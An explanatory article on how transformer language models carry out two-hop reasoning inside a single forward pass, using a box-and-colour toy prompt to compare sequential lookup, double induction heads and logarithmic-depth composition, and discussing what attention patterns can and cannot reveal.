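# Two-step reasoning in transformers and what attention patterns show about it

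## Two-hop questions and how attention moves information

Answering a two-hop question requires two facts in sequence, with the first used to find the second. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a person first recalls that John Lennon performed the song and then that Lennon married Yoko Ono. Lennon's name does not appear in the question. A language model can write out this middle step before it answers. If it instead gives the answer as the very next word, any combining of the two facts has to happen inside the network, during the single pass of computation that produces that word (the forward pass). Researchers call combining facts in this way latent reasoning.

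Most language models are transformers, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For each word in the text, the transformer's attention mechanism computes weights over that word and the words before it. Anyone can print these weights. Two-hop questions are a good way to test whether the weights show which facts went into an answer, because we know in advance which two facts the answer depends on.

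### A small example

The following prompt has everything needed for such a test:

> Ann has box 3. Box 3 holds red. Ben has box 7. Box 7 holds blue. Ann's colour is

The correct next word is "red". The table labels the parts of this problem alongside those of the "Imagine" question from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024).

| Term | Box prompt | "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" |
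|---|---|---|
| Source entity (the question names it) | Ann | Imagine |
| Bridge entity (links the two facts, unnamed in the question) | box 3 | John Lennon |
| Target entity (the answer) | red | Yoko Ono |
| Intermediate fact (source to bridge) | Ann has box 3 | John Lennon performed "Imagine" |
| Second fact (bridge to target) | Box 3 holds red | John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono |
| Answer position (last token of the prompt) | the final "is" | the final "is" |

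The answer depends on the intermediate fact, but that fact does not contain the answer. For example, "Ann has box 3" does not mention a colour.

The two columns also differ in where the facts are. The box prompt supplies in-context facts, which are written in the text, so one can measure how much attention each receives. The "Imagine" question relies on stored facts, which the model learned in training and holds in its weights. The prompt contains no sentence about Lennon to attend to, so the bridge can exist only as an internal state of the network.

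Ben and his box add a second chain to the prompt. Without it, the prompt would contain only one colour, and a model could output that colour without connecting anything to Ann. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave such prompts to three pretrained models of seven to eight billion parameters. Once a second chain was present, the models resorted to guessing between the chains.

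Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, used scenes much like the box prompt, with four people, four boxes and four colours. They also asked the matching one-hop questions (which box does Bob have, what colour is in box D). Their two models run the same stack of layers four times, with a readable prediction after each run. After the first run, both models answered nearly every one-hop question correctly but failed on 42% and 35% of the two-hop questions. So combining the two facts is a separate task from looking up either one.

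### What one layer does

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Real tokenizers can split one word into several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that one Llama model uses four for "Colosseum". For simplicity, each word, numeral, full stop and "'s" counts as one token here, so the box prompt has 24 tokens and the answer position is the 24th.

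Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to it. The running total at one position is that position's residual stream. With x for the stream at a position, a for what attention adds and m for what the feed-forward part adds, one layer computes

x_new = x_old + a + m.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream at each token is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so different layers can use different subspaces of it for different things. Some of those subspaces hold information about other tokens. For example, the stream at "red" begins as a code for the word "red", but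 a few layers later it may also hold the number of the box and the name of the owner.

Attention is what brings such information in. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, eight in the original design. In each head, three learned matrices turn the stream at every position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at the reading position determines what to look for, the keys determine where a match is, and the values determine what a match contributes. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices Q, K and V, with d for the length of a key, the head computes

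softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Step by step, for a single reading position:

1. Take the dot product of its query with the key at every position. A large product means a good match.
2. Divide each product by √d. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and without the division the next step would often put almost everything on one position, which makes learning slow.
3. Set the score of every later position to minus infinity. This is the causal mask.
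4. Apply softmax: exponentiate each score and divide by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to one. These results are the attention pattern of that head at that position.
5. Add up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A further learned matrix converts the sum into the form in which the head adds it to the residual stream.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the answer position in one head has a score of 4 for "red", 2 for "blue" and 0 for each of the other 22 tokens, including its own. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.65 for "red", 0.09 for "blue" and 0.012 for each of the rest. The four tokens of "Ann has box 3" together receive just under 5%. Softmax never gives an unmasked position a weight of exactly zero, which is why people who study these patterns speak of "little or no" weight.

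The causal mask prevents a token from receiving information from later tokens. In the box prompt, "red" comes after "Ann has box 3" and can receive information from it, but no token in the first sentence can receive information from the second. The order of the facts differs between studies. Guo and colleagues always put the source-to-bridge fact first, whereas Mu and Wang put all the box–colour lines before all the person–box lines. In Mu and Wang's order, the owner's name cannot reach the colour word at any layer.

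The rest of the layer is the feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). In the original design it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ separately at each position, where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned. An MLP can transform what is already at a position, and it may well add stored knowledge there, but it cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the text. Attention is the only component that carries information between positions, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) build their method on this fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the stream at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the model to output "red", the stream at the final "is" must by then produce a high score for "red".

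### Where a position reads, and what it gets

Attention weights determine only which positions a given position reads from. What moves depends on the value vectors, which are computed with different matrices. Elhage and colleagues treat the two as separable operations, so one could record all the attention weights of a run, hold them fixed, and still study what passes along each connection. A large weight may move very little information, because some heads put their weight on a default token when nothing in the text matches, and the value vector there is small.

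Attention weights also become harder to interpret in deeper layers. A first-layer weight on "red" applies to the word itself, but a tenth-layer weight applies to whatever the previous nine layers have gathered at that position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, conclude that this mixing makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that input tokens remain largely identifiable from the state at their own position despite heavy mixing, though less so in later layers. The state at "red" in a late layer is therefore still mostly recognisable as "red", but it may also contain information from other words.

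### Induction heads: a one-hop lookup in two layers

The best understood mechanism for looking something up in a prompt is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behavior, which is to raise the probability that [B] comes next after text of the form [A][B] … [A]. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers.

Take a stripped-down version of the box prompt, "Ann 3 Ben 7 Ann", where the right continuation is "3".

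In the first layer, a head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token. The position of "3" then holds its own identity and the information that "Ann" came before it, in separate subspaces. The position of "7" likewise holds "7" and "Ben".

In the second layer, the last "Ann" produces a query that matches keys built from the copied part. It matches the key at "3", because that position holds a copy of "Ann", but not the key at "7". Most of the attention weight goes to "3", the value there carries that token's identity, and the model outputs "3".

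One layer cannot do this. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that "3" and the second "Ann" share no information at the start, so a query and a key have nothing to match on until the first head has done its copying. They trained a simplified two-layer network on item–label pairs like these and showed that 19 adjustable quantities fully describe its learning. Three of the 19 grew large and were enough by themselves. One makes each label attend to its item, one makes the final item attend to the right label, and one outputs that label. The network had no MLPs, which this task does not need. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces the same matching circuit in another two-layer transformer, where the second layer reads out whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current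 state.

In full sentences, the copying has to cover a slightly longer distance, since "Ann" and "3" are three tokens apart in "Ann has box 3". This is not a major obstacle, because Elhage and colleagues found induction heads that rely on both a head attending to the previous token and a head attending to the last several tokens.

In the second layer of this example, the last "Ann" puts its attention weight on "3" and almost none on the first "Ann", although the first "Ann" is the reason "3" was the right place to read. The first "Ann" had its effect one layer earlier, by changing the key at "3". The second-layer pattern alone therefore shows the result of the match but not the token that made it possible.

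As Elhage and colleagues describe, an earlier head can affect a later head's query, keys or values. The query and keys determine where the later head reads, and the values determine what it picks up. The induction head relies on an earlier head changing its keys. Two-hop questions in context generalise the induction head's task, as Guo and colleagues note, because the answer needs one lookup from "Ann" to "3" and another from "3" to "red". The result of the first lookup can enter the second through the query or through the keys and values. In sequential lookup, the answer position first fetches the bridge and then, in a later layer, uses it in a new query to fetch the target. Small models trained on two-hop tasks can learn to do this. In composition at the fact tokens, the model combines the two facts at their own tokens before the answer position reads them, and the keys and values carry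 the result.

### Four ways to look inside

Researchers can investigate which of these a model uses by reading its internal states without changing them, or by changing something and recording the effect on the output.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate state to show which tokens that state already makes likely. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying it to the layer 20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. A probe is a small classifier trained on internal states to predict a property, such as which box Ann has.

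Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another. When Lincroft and colleagues move the "Tower" state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the landmark, and swapping the English sentence for an Italian one traces the language. The box prompt is naturally paired with one in which Ann and Ben have exchanged boxes.

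Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to chosen others by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. If the output stays the same, the model did not need that connection. All of these tools can miss some effects. For example, patching a single place can miss effects that depend on two places at once, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised cases.

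### The missing glance

Suppose a transformer reads the box prompt and outputs "red". A researcher prints the attention pattern at the final "is" for every head in every layer. The patterns show plenty of weight on "red" and almost none, in any head, on "Ann has box 3". We call an attention pattern a bypass when the answer position gives the intermediate fact little or no weight.

If Ann and Ben exchange boxes, the correct answer becomes "blue", and only the two sentences about who has which box change. A model that keeps answering correctly across such exchanges must be getting that information to the final "is", and only attention can bring it there. But the route can be indirect. In an early layer, attention could copy the fact that Ann has box 3 to any token after that sentence, such as "red" or the second "Ann" in the question, and a later layer could move it on from there.

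A model that ignores the box could produce the same printout. In this prompt, Ann is the first person and red is the first colour, so a model that had only learned to pair the first name with the first colour would also output "red", with its attention weight on the same word. A route to the right answer that does not use the bridge entity is called a shortcut.

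## Looking up one fact after the other from the answer position

Sequential lookup should be visible in attention patterns. The answer position has to read the bridge before it can find the target, so at least one head must put weight from that position on "Ann has box 3". The most fully described example is a small transformer that Guo and colleagues trained from scratch on two-hop questions.

### The task and the network

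Guo and colleagues removed all connecting words from their training data, so each fact is two tokens. "Ann has box 3" becomes "Ann 3", and "Box 3 holds red" becomes "3 red". Every sequence has five two-hop chains, or ten facts (20 tokens). A start marker comes before the facts, and the source entity of one chain follows them as the question. With the answer, the total is 23 tokens. The chains come in random order and may interleave, but within each chain the source-to-bridge fact comes first.

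The vocabulary has 30 tokens. A token that is a bridge in one sequence can be a source or a target in the next, so the network gains nothing by memorising individual tokens. A random guess would be right one time in 30, or one time in five if limited to the five targets.

The network has three layers with one attention head in each. It also has MLPs, but accuracy barely changed when Guo and colleagues skipped all of them, either early in training or at the end. That leaves three attention patterns to explain the behavior, compared with hundreds in a typical language model, so this should be a favorable case for reading a mechanism from attention patterns.

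With two chains instead of five, the box prompt in this format is:

> Ann 3 Ben 7 3 red 7 blue Ann

The last "Ann" is both the question and the answer position, and the right continuation is "red".

### What each layer does

After 10,000 training steps, the network answers almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues call its final method the sequential query mechanism, and it works as follows:

1. The first two layers work as an induction head. In the first, the second token of each fact copies the token before it, by position alone, so "3" in "Ann 3" now also holds "Ann", "red" holds "3" and "blue" holds "7".
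2. In the second layer, the last "Ann" finds the copy of "Ann" at "3" and copies "3" into its own residual stream. The network could stop here if the question were which box Ann has.
3. In the third layer, the answer position produces its query from the "3" it has just fetched. The query matches the copy of "3" held at "red", and the value at "red" raises the score of "red" in the output.

The third-layer query contains "3", but it does not match the "3" in "Ann 3" because the keys come from the copied part of each token's state, which in this case is "Ann". This works only if the state keeps a token's own identity separate from the copy of its neighbour. Guo and colleagues checked this by comparing the value vectors with the original token vectors. The two were less similar than random vectors of that length would be, which suggests that the copies occupy their own subspace.

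The attention maps at step 10,000 fit this account. The answer position attends only to the correct bridge in the second layer and to the correct target in the third, so the weight on the intermediate fact appears in only one layer. Someone who printed only the last layer would see weight on "red" and none on "Ann 3", and could easily mistake this for a bypass.

The attention pattern at the answer position can also mislead in the full-sentence version of the box prompt, which ends in "Ann's colour is". The name in the question comes three tokens before the answer position, so a transformer could do both lookups at "Ann" and then move the result to "is". The pattern at "is" would then show no weight on the intermediate fact in any layer, even though the model had looked up the facts one after the other. This can't happen in Guo and colleagues' task, because the name in the question is the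 last token.

The mechanism works whichever fact comes first, because the answer position comes after both and can look them up in either order. Guo and colleagues trained on only one order, so their results do not show whether a network trained on the other order would learn the same mechanism.

### One layer per hop

Each further hop requires another fetch, which depends on the result of the one before. A layer's attention weights depend on the output of earlier layers, so two dependent fetches at the same position cannot happen in the same layer. A chain of k hops therefore needs k + 1 layers, one for the copying and one for each hop.

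An alternative design, the double induction head, combines the facts at the tokens where they appear, and its depth grows only with the logarithm of k. Guo and colleagues did not find it in their network. Both designs fit in three layers when there are two hops, so depth would not have made training more likely to produce the double induction head.

Only latent reasoning needs additional layers for each step. When a model writes out the intermediate steps, it can reuse the same layers because each step gets its own forward pass. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained three-layer transformers on fragments of longer chains, in which each value is the previous one plus or minus a fixed number. They then tested the models on complete chains of 5, 10 and 15 values, which the models wrote out one value at a time. Accuracy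 on whole chains was low without examples in the prompt and rose sharply with them.

### Before the lookup, a guess

The network learns the lookup abruptly. In roughly the first 400 training steps, it learns to output one of the five targets, with about equal probability for each, but not which one belongs to the question. Somewhat after step 800, it switches to the right answer. Each step uses 512 new sequences, so the switch comes after about 400,000 examples.

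Even to guess, the network has to separate targets from bridges. Both appear as the second token of a fact, and their identities change in every sequence. But a bridge also appears as the first token of another fact, so the network separates the two by adding up the second tokens and subtracting the first ones.

In the second layer, each second token attends equally to all the first tokens before it and copies a mixture of them. In the third layer, the answer position attends equally to all the second tokens. The value at each second token raises that token's score and lowers the scores of the first tokens in its mixture. The table shows this calculation for the short prompt, simplified so that every addition or subtraction counts as one.

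| Value read from | Ann | Ben | 3 | 7 | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3" in "Ann 3" | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "7" in "Ben 7" | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| "red" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| "blue" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

"Red" and "blue" tie for first place, and the network gives each about half the probability. A bridge always loses at least one point because it comes directly before its target.

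Guo and colleagues measured the actual sizes of these effects with the logit lens. At step 400, the value at a target token added 7.14 to that target's score and subtracted 1.55 from the scores of bridges that came before it. For bridges that came after it, the effect was only −0.02. The subtraction therefore depends on what the prompt contains up to that point, not on a memorised list of tokens to suppress.

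The paper is not entirely consistent about what the first layer does at this stage. In the main text, the second token in each pair already copies the first, but in the appendix, every token attends evenly to all the tokens before it. The guess works either way because it doesn't use the individual copies.

During this phase, the answer position attends to the intermediate fact. In the short prompt, the "3" in "Ann 3" gets a quarter of the third-layer weight, and "red" gets another quarter. But the output would be the same tie if Ann and Ben exchanged boxes, so the network hasn't connected Ann's box to its colour. Attention to the intermediate fact is therefore not enough to show that a model has used it to choose the answer.

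Part of the mechanism the model used for guessing also remains after it stops guessing. By step 2,000, well after the abrupt change, the value at a target token added 11.50 to its own score and subtracted 4.80 from the scores of earlier bridges, about three times as much as before. The model no longer needs this subtraction to find the answer. The subtraction does no harm, because the answer position reads the right target and the bridges are wrong answers anyway.

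### A model with three parameters

Why does the change come so suddenly? Guo and colleagues reduced the final mechanism to three adjustable numbers, one for the strength of each connection: α for the copying in layer 1, β for the fetch of the bridge in layer 2 and γ for the fetch of the target in layer 3. Let

S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M),

which is the softmax weight on a position with score u when M other positions have a score of zero. If all tokens start with codes that have nothing in common, their equations simplify to:

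- w₁ = S(α, N), how completely a second token copies its first
- w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N), how completely the answer position fetches the bridge
- w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N), how completely it fetches the target
- loss = −log S(30w₃, V), where V is the size of the vocabulary.

N sets the number of competing positions. β and γ enter through products, so a larger β hardly helps if poor copying makes w₁ small. If the bridge does not arrive either, w₂ is also small and a larger γ helps even less.

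Suppose there are 20 competing positions at every step and all three parameters start at zero. Then w₁ and w₂ are both 1/21, or about 0.048, and raising γ from 0 to 1 raises the target's score by only 0.048 × 0.048, or about 0.002. If w₁ and w₂ were close to 1, it would raise the score by almost 1. Training is therefore very slow at first, but each connection makes the others more useful as it grows. When Guo and colleagues trained this model by gradient descent, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then fell steeply as all three parameters rose sharply together.

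They attribute the transformer's early improvement to the guessing mechanism and its sudden drop in loss to the sequential lookup. Their evidence is the three-parameter model, which contains the lookup but cannot guess among targets. Its loss drops suddenly, with no gradual early improvement.

The second conclusion is plausible, but the simulation shows only that three connections of this kind are enough to produce a sudden drop, not that they produced the drop in the transformer. Guo and colleagues built the three connections into the simulated model by hand and set the scores of all others to zero, so it could not have learned anything else. Because the equations leave out the double induction head, the simulation also cannot explain why the transformer learned sequential lookup instead. A more direct test would be to block the answer position from attending to the bridge in the transformer's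 second layer throughout training and see whether the drop still occurs.

Guo and colleagues linked this to the real network by tracking the same three connections in the transformer's attention weights during training. These also strengthened around the time of the drop, which is good supporting evidence but only a correlation. They report consistent results across random seeds but do not give the number of seeds, so readers cannot tell how rare a different outcome would be.

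### Pretrained models and distracting chains

Pretrained language models also guess when a prompt has a second chain. Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether they guess in the same way as the small network. The prompts use six sentence templates on four topics (family relations, geography, biology and arithmetic), filled in with common first names, languages or invented words such as "Zorvath". In one template, a species belongs to a genus, the genus belongs to a family, and the prompt ends with "Therefore, [A] is classified under the family". Guo and colleagues measured the probability of the correct next token.

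With a single chain in the prompt, Llama2-7B usually gives the right answer. Adding one distracting chain roughly halves the probability of that answer in every topic. With up to five chains, the model assigns the correct target about the same probability as each wrong one. Guo and colleagues conclude that Llama2-7B uses the random-guessing mechanism and is at a stage just before the abrupt change.

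The output probabilities show that the model fails to select the right chain, but not that it fails by the same adding and subtracting as the small network. A model could arrive at an even split in other ways, for example by favouring words at the end of a sentence, which in these templates would often be enough to rule out the source.

Three other pretrained models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B, behaved much like Llama2-7B when there was one distracting chain. With more distracting chains, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct target a higher probability than the distractors, but OLMo-7B gave it a lower probability. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models are closer to the change.

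Guo and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one correct chain and one distracting chain, for 1,000 steps with four prompts per step. Afterwards the model gave the right answer with high probability, even when the prompt had four distracting chains instead of one. They had predicted this result, because a mechanism that matches entities does not depend on how many other chains there are.

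The result is hard to explain by a rule that only works for two chains, such as telling the first one from the second. It is consistent with sequential lookup, but also with combining the two facts at their own tokens, because a model that did this would also match entities and should also handle extra chains. Distinguishing the two would require looking inside the fine-tuned model, for example by changing the bridge held at the answer position and checking whether the answer changes with it.

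Llama2-7B is also an old model. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, newer models can answer two-hop and three-hop questions without writing out the steps (chain of thought, or "CoT"). Their two-hop performance improves smoothly when the prompt includes filler tokens or repeats the problem. Llama2-7B's failures are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, and its success after fine-tuning is weak evidence about which mechanism they use.

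### When the early rule stays in use

In Guo and colleagues' network, the lookup replaces the guess on every question. But *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a network that kept using an early rule of thumb wherever it worked and learned a general method for the remaining cases.

In their task, the network reads a short program and gives the value of a variable. For example, if the program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the query is for z, the answer is 8 and finding it takes three hops. The actual programs have 16 assignments and a final query that takes one to four hops to answer. They also include distracting chains, some of which branch off from the correct one. The network is larger than Guo and colleagues', with 12 layers, eight heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters.

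Training again had distinct phases:

- Up to step 800, the network learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy was about 12%, close to the 10% expected from picking a digit at random.
- Accuracy then jumped to 56%, where it stayed until about step 14,000. The network mostly gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second.
- After that, it learned to trace the assignments, and its accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%.

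The first-line rule does so well because Wu and colleagues favoured long chains when they generated the programs, and the number at the root of a long chain tends to appear early. During the second phase, the network was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. It was also more accurate on questions with more hops, because their answers tended to come first. Anyone who judged the network by its multi-hop accuracy at this stage could have concluded that it was tracing the assignments.

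Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find the number's route. The second run of each program had a different number at the root of the chain, so a successful patch changed the output to that number.

In the fully trained network, the result depended on where the answer was. When it was on line 1 and the question needed more than one hop, the number went straight to the final colon, the answer position, in the earliest layers. Patching the colon's state in those layers changed the output in more than 80% of cases, even though the assignments in the program still led to the old number. The network kept using this shortcut for these programs through the rest of training, long after it had learned to trace assignments.

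For other programs, the number moved along the chain. In the example above, the 8 would go from the line b = 8 to the "b" in q = b and then to the "q" in z = q, mostly in layers 6 to 9. It reached the queried variable by about layer 10, and three heads in layer 11 moved it to the colon. One head took part in both the second and third hops, so the network did not learn entirely separate mechanisms for each hop. Part of the route remains unexplained, because the signal disappeared after the second assignment in four-hop programs.

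The number travels through the assignment lines themselves, so this is composition at the fact tokens. It differs from Guo and colleagues' sequential lookup, in which the answer position looks up one fact and uses it to find the next. The number can move forward because a program defines each variable before another line refers to it. In the box prompt, the equivalent would be to put "Box 3 holds red" before "Ann has box 3", so that the colour could reach the sentence about Ann.

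Both networks store different kinds of information in separate parts of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues identified ten directions that carry the number and 26 that carry the variable name. Swapping only those directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. This is stronger evidence for separate storage than the similarity measurements in Guo and colleagues' network, because Wu and colleagues changed the internal state and observed the result.

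Because the shortcut survives, the 99.9% accuracy does not show that the network follows the chain on every problem it solves. Wu and colleagues could isolate the tracing mechanism only by setting aside the programs that the early rule could solve. Averaging over all programs would have mixed tracing with the shortcut.

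## Combining the facts before the answer position reads them

A model can answer a two-hop question for the right reason even if the answer position does not attend to the intermediate fact in any layer. An earlier token can combine the two facts, and the answer position can then read the result from that token alone.

### The double induction head

The double induction head is the simplest design of this kind. Guo and colleagues describe it as a two-hop version of a construction that Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky gave in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024). Take the short prompt again:

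> Ann 3 Ben 7 3 red 7 blue Ann

1. In the first layer, the second token of each fact copies the first, as in sequential lookup. The "3" in "Ann 3" now also holds "Ann", and "red" holds "3".
2. In the second layer, "red" produces a query from its stored "3". The query matches the earlier "3", and "red" copies the "Ann" stored there.
3. In the third layer, the last "Ann" produces a query from its own identity. It matches the copy of "Ann" at "red", and the value there raises the score of "red".

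This computation produces a bypass, since the answer position never needs to read "Ann 3". It is still two-step reasoning, because the answer depends on both facts and on the box that links them. If Ann and Ben exchange boxes, the "red" position receives "Ben" in the second layer and the "blue" position receives "Ann", so the last "Ann" matches "blue".

For this design to work, the second-layer head has to choose the 3 in "Ann 3" from the two 3s before "red". It could use position to do this, because the second tokens of facts occupy every other position. In the third layer, both "red" and the 3 in "Ann 3" hold a copy of "Ann". The last "Ann" has to match only the copy made in the second layer, so the two copies need separate subspaces.

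The second layer also combines the facts in every chain at once. While "red" picks up "Ann", "blue" picks up "Ben", even though the question isn't about Ben. In sequential lookup, the answer position fetches the bridge only for the person in the question. Finding "Ben" stored at "blue" would therefore suggest that the model combines facts at their own tokens.

Guo and colleagues call this mechanism hypothetical because their own network learned sequential lookup instead. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) that when several circuits are possible, the one a network learns can depend on its initial weights.

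### The later fact carries the result

The double induction head works only if "Ann has box 3" comes first, because "red" has to read it and the causal mask blocks anything later. With the facts the other way round, the prompt becomes:

> 3 red 7 blue Ann 3 Ben 7 Ann

Now "red" comes too early to receive "Ann" at any layer, but the "3" in "Ann 3" can receive "red". After the usual copying in the first layer, this "3" matches the "3" stored at "red" and copies "red" in the second layer. In the third layer, the last "Ann" matches the "Ann" stored at the same "3" and copies "red" from there. The answer position never reads "3 red", the only fact that contains the answer.

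In both orders, the later fact carries the result, so the answer position can skip the earlier one. The double induction head could therefore explain why the answer position gives "Ann has box 3" no weight when that fact comes first, but not when "Box 3 holds red" comes first. If the model gives "Ann has box 3" no weight at the answer position in the second case, it must be using a shortcut or passing the information through a later token, such as the second "Ann" in "Ann's colour is".

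A researcher could therefore learn something by reversing the order of the facts and printing the attention patterns again. But the comparison is weaker if the model saw mostly one order in training, because it might use a different mechanism for the other order or fail.

Order does affect pretrained language models once they are fine-tuned. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions of two to four hops with up to 20 documents, and varied the order of the documents that contained the facts. Before fine-tuning, the order had no consistent effect. After fine-tuning, all eight models with a causal mask did best when the documents followed the reasoning chain, like putting Ann's box before the box's colour. They scored 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points higher with this order than with the dataset's original order, and 1.4 to 4.3 points lower than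 the original with the reverse order.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models without the mask over the documents, so that each document could attend to all the others. Accuracy rose for all eight models, by between 0.5 and 7.8 points, and document order mattered less for most of them. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) does the same, letting all tokens of the problem statement attend to each other.

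These results suggest that the mask is part of the reason order matters. They do not explain why the models are more accurate when the documents follow the order of the chain, since the mask lets tokens in the later document attend to the earlier one in either order. They also measure accuracy, so they cannot show where the models combine the facts.

### Doubling the distance with each layer

A single attention layer of limited size cannot combine long lists of facts, however they are arranged. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves this by imagining three people. In the box example, Faye has the list of colours, Grace has the list of owners, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message, but they cannot talk to each other. Faye does not know which box matters, so she would have to send nearly her whole list, which is more than the layer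 has room for. The proof does not rule out a one-layer solution for a task with only two people and two boxes, because the lists are so short.

With more layers, information can pass between all the facts in parallel. Sequential lookup doesn't use this parallelism and needs k + 1 layers for k hops. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with a causal mask can solve a similar task, in which each further hop leads to an earlier place in the text, with far fewer layers.

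Suppose a chain leads from A to B, C, D and finally E. The later hops come first in the text, and the question is A:

> D E C D B C A B A

The first layer copies each token to the position after it. The second layer gives each token a pointer one hop along the chain, so the last A points to the B in "A B", that B points to the C in "B C", and so on. In the third layer, each token attends to the token it points to and copies that token's pointer. The last A now points to C, and C points to E. In the fourth layer, A attends to C and copies its pointer, so A now points to E, four hops away.

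Each layer after the second doubles the distance:

| Hops in the question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers at one hop per layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Layers with doubling | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Doubling helps with longer chains but not with two-hop questions. In the example above, the answer position attends to the B in "A B" for the first three layers and to C in the fourth. It never attends to the D in "C D" or to E, so it skips half the chain, including the token that contains the answer.

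Sanford and colleagues also trained networks of two to six layers on sequences of about 100 tokens, with questions of up to 16 hops. Networks with four, five and six layers performed well up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively. The theorem gives the depth required for k hops as log₂ k, rounded down, plus 2. Four layers would then handle up to seven hops, so the trained networks fit the formula better between powers of two if the logarithm is rounded up.

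The attention patterns suggest that the networks learned something close to doubling. For a 16-hop question, the construction uses jumps of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops in layers two to six. In the trained six-layer network, the heads that Sanford and colleagues plotted for one sequence matched jumps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8. A four-layer network got 61% of tokens wrong on 16-hop questions, and its deeper heads did not match any particular jump.

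This evidence comes from attention maps without any intervention, but it is stronger than most evidence of that kind because the construction predicts specific and unusual patterns. A head is unlikely to attend eight hops away by accident. The training probably helped, since the networks had to give an answer at every token, which directly rewarded combining facts early.

Doubling also has limits. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, describe a task in which L lookups need L + 1 layers, unless the network's width grows as a power of the prompt's length. The question, at the end of the prompt, supplies an extra input that changes what the later lookups return. Fact tokens come before the question, so they would have to store a separate result for every possible value of that input. Without the causal mask, fact tokens could attend to the question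 first, and a depth of about log L would be enough.

Chen and colleagues prove their limit unconditionally, whereas Sanford and colleagues' proof that log k layers are necessary depends on a conjecture about parallel computing. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the box prompt, the question supplies only a starting point, so the model can combine the facts before the question names a person.

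### Attending before there is anything to copy

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained two 12-layer transformers with one head per layer, each on a different task. The questions required one to four hops. Unlike Sanford and colleagues, they trained the networks only on the prediction at the last token.

In the number task, each number gives how many places to jump back, and the answer is the letter at the end of the path. Here is a shortened example:

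> k m p 1 3 1

The last "1" leads one place back to "3", which leads three places back to "m".

In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters. The second letter of a pair leads to the earlier pair that begins with it:

> c2 dc ed

The last pair, "ed", leads to "dc", which leads to the answer, "c2".

Urrutia and colleagues summarise what the networks do with three operations, which apply to all positions at once:

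- **Index** (number task): at a number, go back that many places and copy what is there, but only if it is a letter.
- **Retrieval** (letter task): at a pair of letters, find the earlier pair that begins with the second letter and copy it.
- **Reflexive** (both tasks): keep what is already there.

A question with h hops takes h rounds of Index or Retrieval, and the remaining 12 − h layers are Reflexive.

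In the number example, the first round of Index replaces "3" with "m". The last "1" already attends to that position, but the position still holds a number when the round begins, so there is no letter to copy. In the second round, the last "1" attends there again and copies "m". The attention pattern at the answer position can be identical in both layers, even though the answer is copied only in the second.

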